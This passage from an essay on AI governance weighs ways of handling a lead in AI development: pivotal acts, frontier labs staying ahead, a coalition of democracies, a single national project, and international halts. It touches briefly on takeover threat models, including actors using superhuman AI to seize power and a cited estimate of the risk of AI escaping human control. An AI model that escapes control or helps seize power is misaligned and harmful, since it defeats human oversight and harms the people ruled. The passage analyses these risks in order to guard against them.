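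The developer could avoid some of this by giving control of the limit to several governments as soon as it was in place. That would be much better than keeping control itself. However, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that if a project gets far enough ahead, giving power back to others "would be the project's choice", so nobody could force the developer to hand over control if it changed its mind.

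### Staying at the front, or leading as a coalition

Developers have defended milder ways of using a lead. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful companies to be at the front, where they can study the strongest systems and influence the rules. Under this approach, rivals, courts and governments can still object. The approach has also had some influence on the rules, as the changes to California's SB 1047 showed.

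This strategy has no natural end. A company that wants to stay at the front has to keep racing, and each of its rivals can give the same justification. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, an interviewer suggested to Dario Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". But sincerity doesn't solve the problem, because even a completely sincere company would have to raise money and release new models.

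Amodei has gone further than most chief executives in naming companies like his own as a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and asked who might use it to seize power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his remark that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to name AI companies.

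He argues that companies have the data centres and the expertise, and that some have daily contact with a huge number of users, whom they could "brainwash". They mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, so he suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability. Keeping these promises would rule out many secret pivotal acts.

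Amodei wants the United States and its democratic allies to get well ahead in AI. They would refuse to sell China chips or chip-making tools, and could then contain autocracies and limit their worst uses of AI. This resembles a pivotal act by a much larger group, although its members have elections and courts. Amodei accepts that democracies could turn AI on their own people, and he wants to ban its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. His company's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about such a limit.

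Quartz describes his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The policy would suit Anthropic, which sells to the US government and competes with Chinese developers. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a coalition of democracies if there is a serious chance that the first AGI project will end up ruling the world. Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project.

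The note defends leaving most countries out partly by counting in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a good argument against autocracy, but it makes excluding more than seven billion people seem minor.

### One national project or several

A government could also merge its country's developers into a single project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project may be the most secure option, because it can impose strict checks on staff and buildings. But companies and single countries would lack legitimacy once their decisions affected all of humanity. According to the paper, an alliance of several accountable democracies would probably have more legitimacy.

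Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether Western AGI projects should merge into one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. It would probably make models harder to steal, but thieves would also try harder. The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no rival to check it, and it would be closer to the government because there is only one president to work with.

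Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They ask what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power". The same question applies to a developer that promises to take only one decisive action.

Some opponents of this proposal would rather keep several projects and limit how far any of them can get ahead. The leader might have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as well as the amount of computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it was growing more than tenfold a year in 2025. At that rate, competitors could always buy a model less than a year behind the leader's best, though even that gap could be large during an intelligence explosion.

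Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10%. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is far higher. Someone who agreed with him could accept their whole analysis of power and still prefer one project, or one decisive action, to several companies racing.

Other proposals try to avoid having a leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states halt development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. This requires far more cooperation than a pivotal act, but it gives the states bound by the limit a say in setting it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to end such a halt, and warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any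 single member state. If that happened, someone would need to be able to restrain the project, even if nearly every country had agreed to it.

### What a good aim changes

A good aim makes some abuses less likely. People who want only to prevent a catastrophe have less reason to use their power for profit or office, and little reason to resist restraints, since they don't want to do what restraints forbid. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a group's aims from whether it lets others stop it while they still can. By that standard Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave METR's evaluators access, but it also put its founders beyond the control of other shareholders.

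Good intentions solve only part of the problem. A mistaken shutdown does as much damage when the people responsible meant well, and their successors inherit the same access. Good intentions may even make a group harder to stop, because its members can see every objection as a threat to humanity's survival. A private act to prevent extinction might still be justified if extinction were close and certain, but the people judging the danger would gain power by concluding that it was that great.
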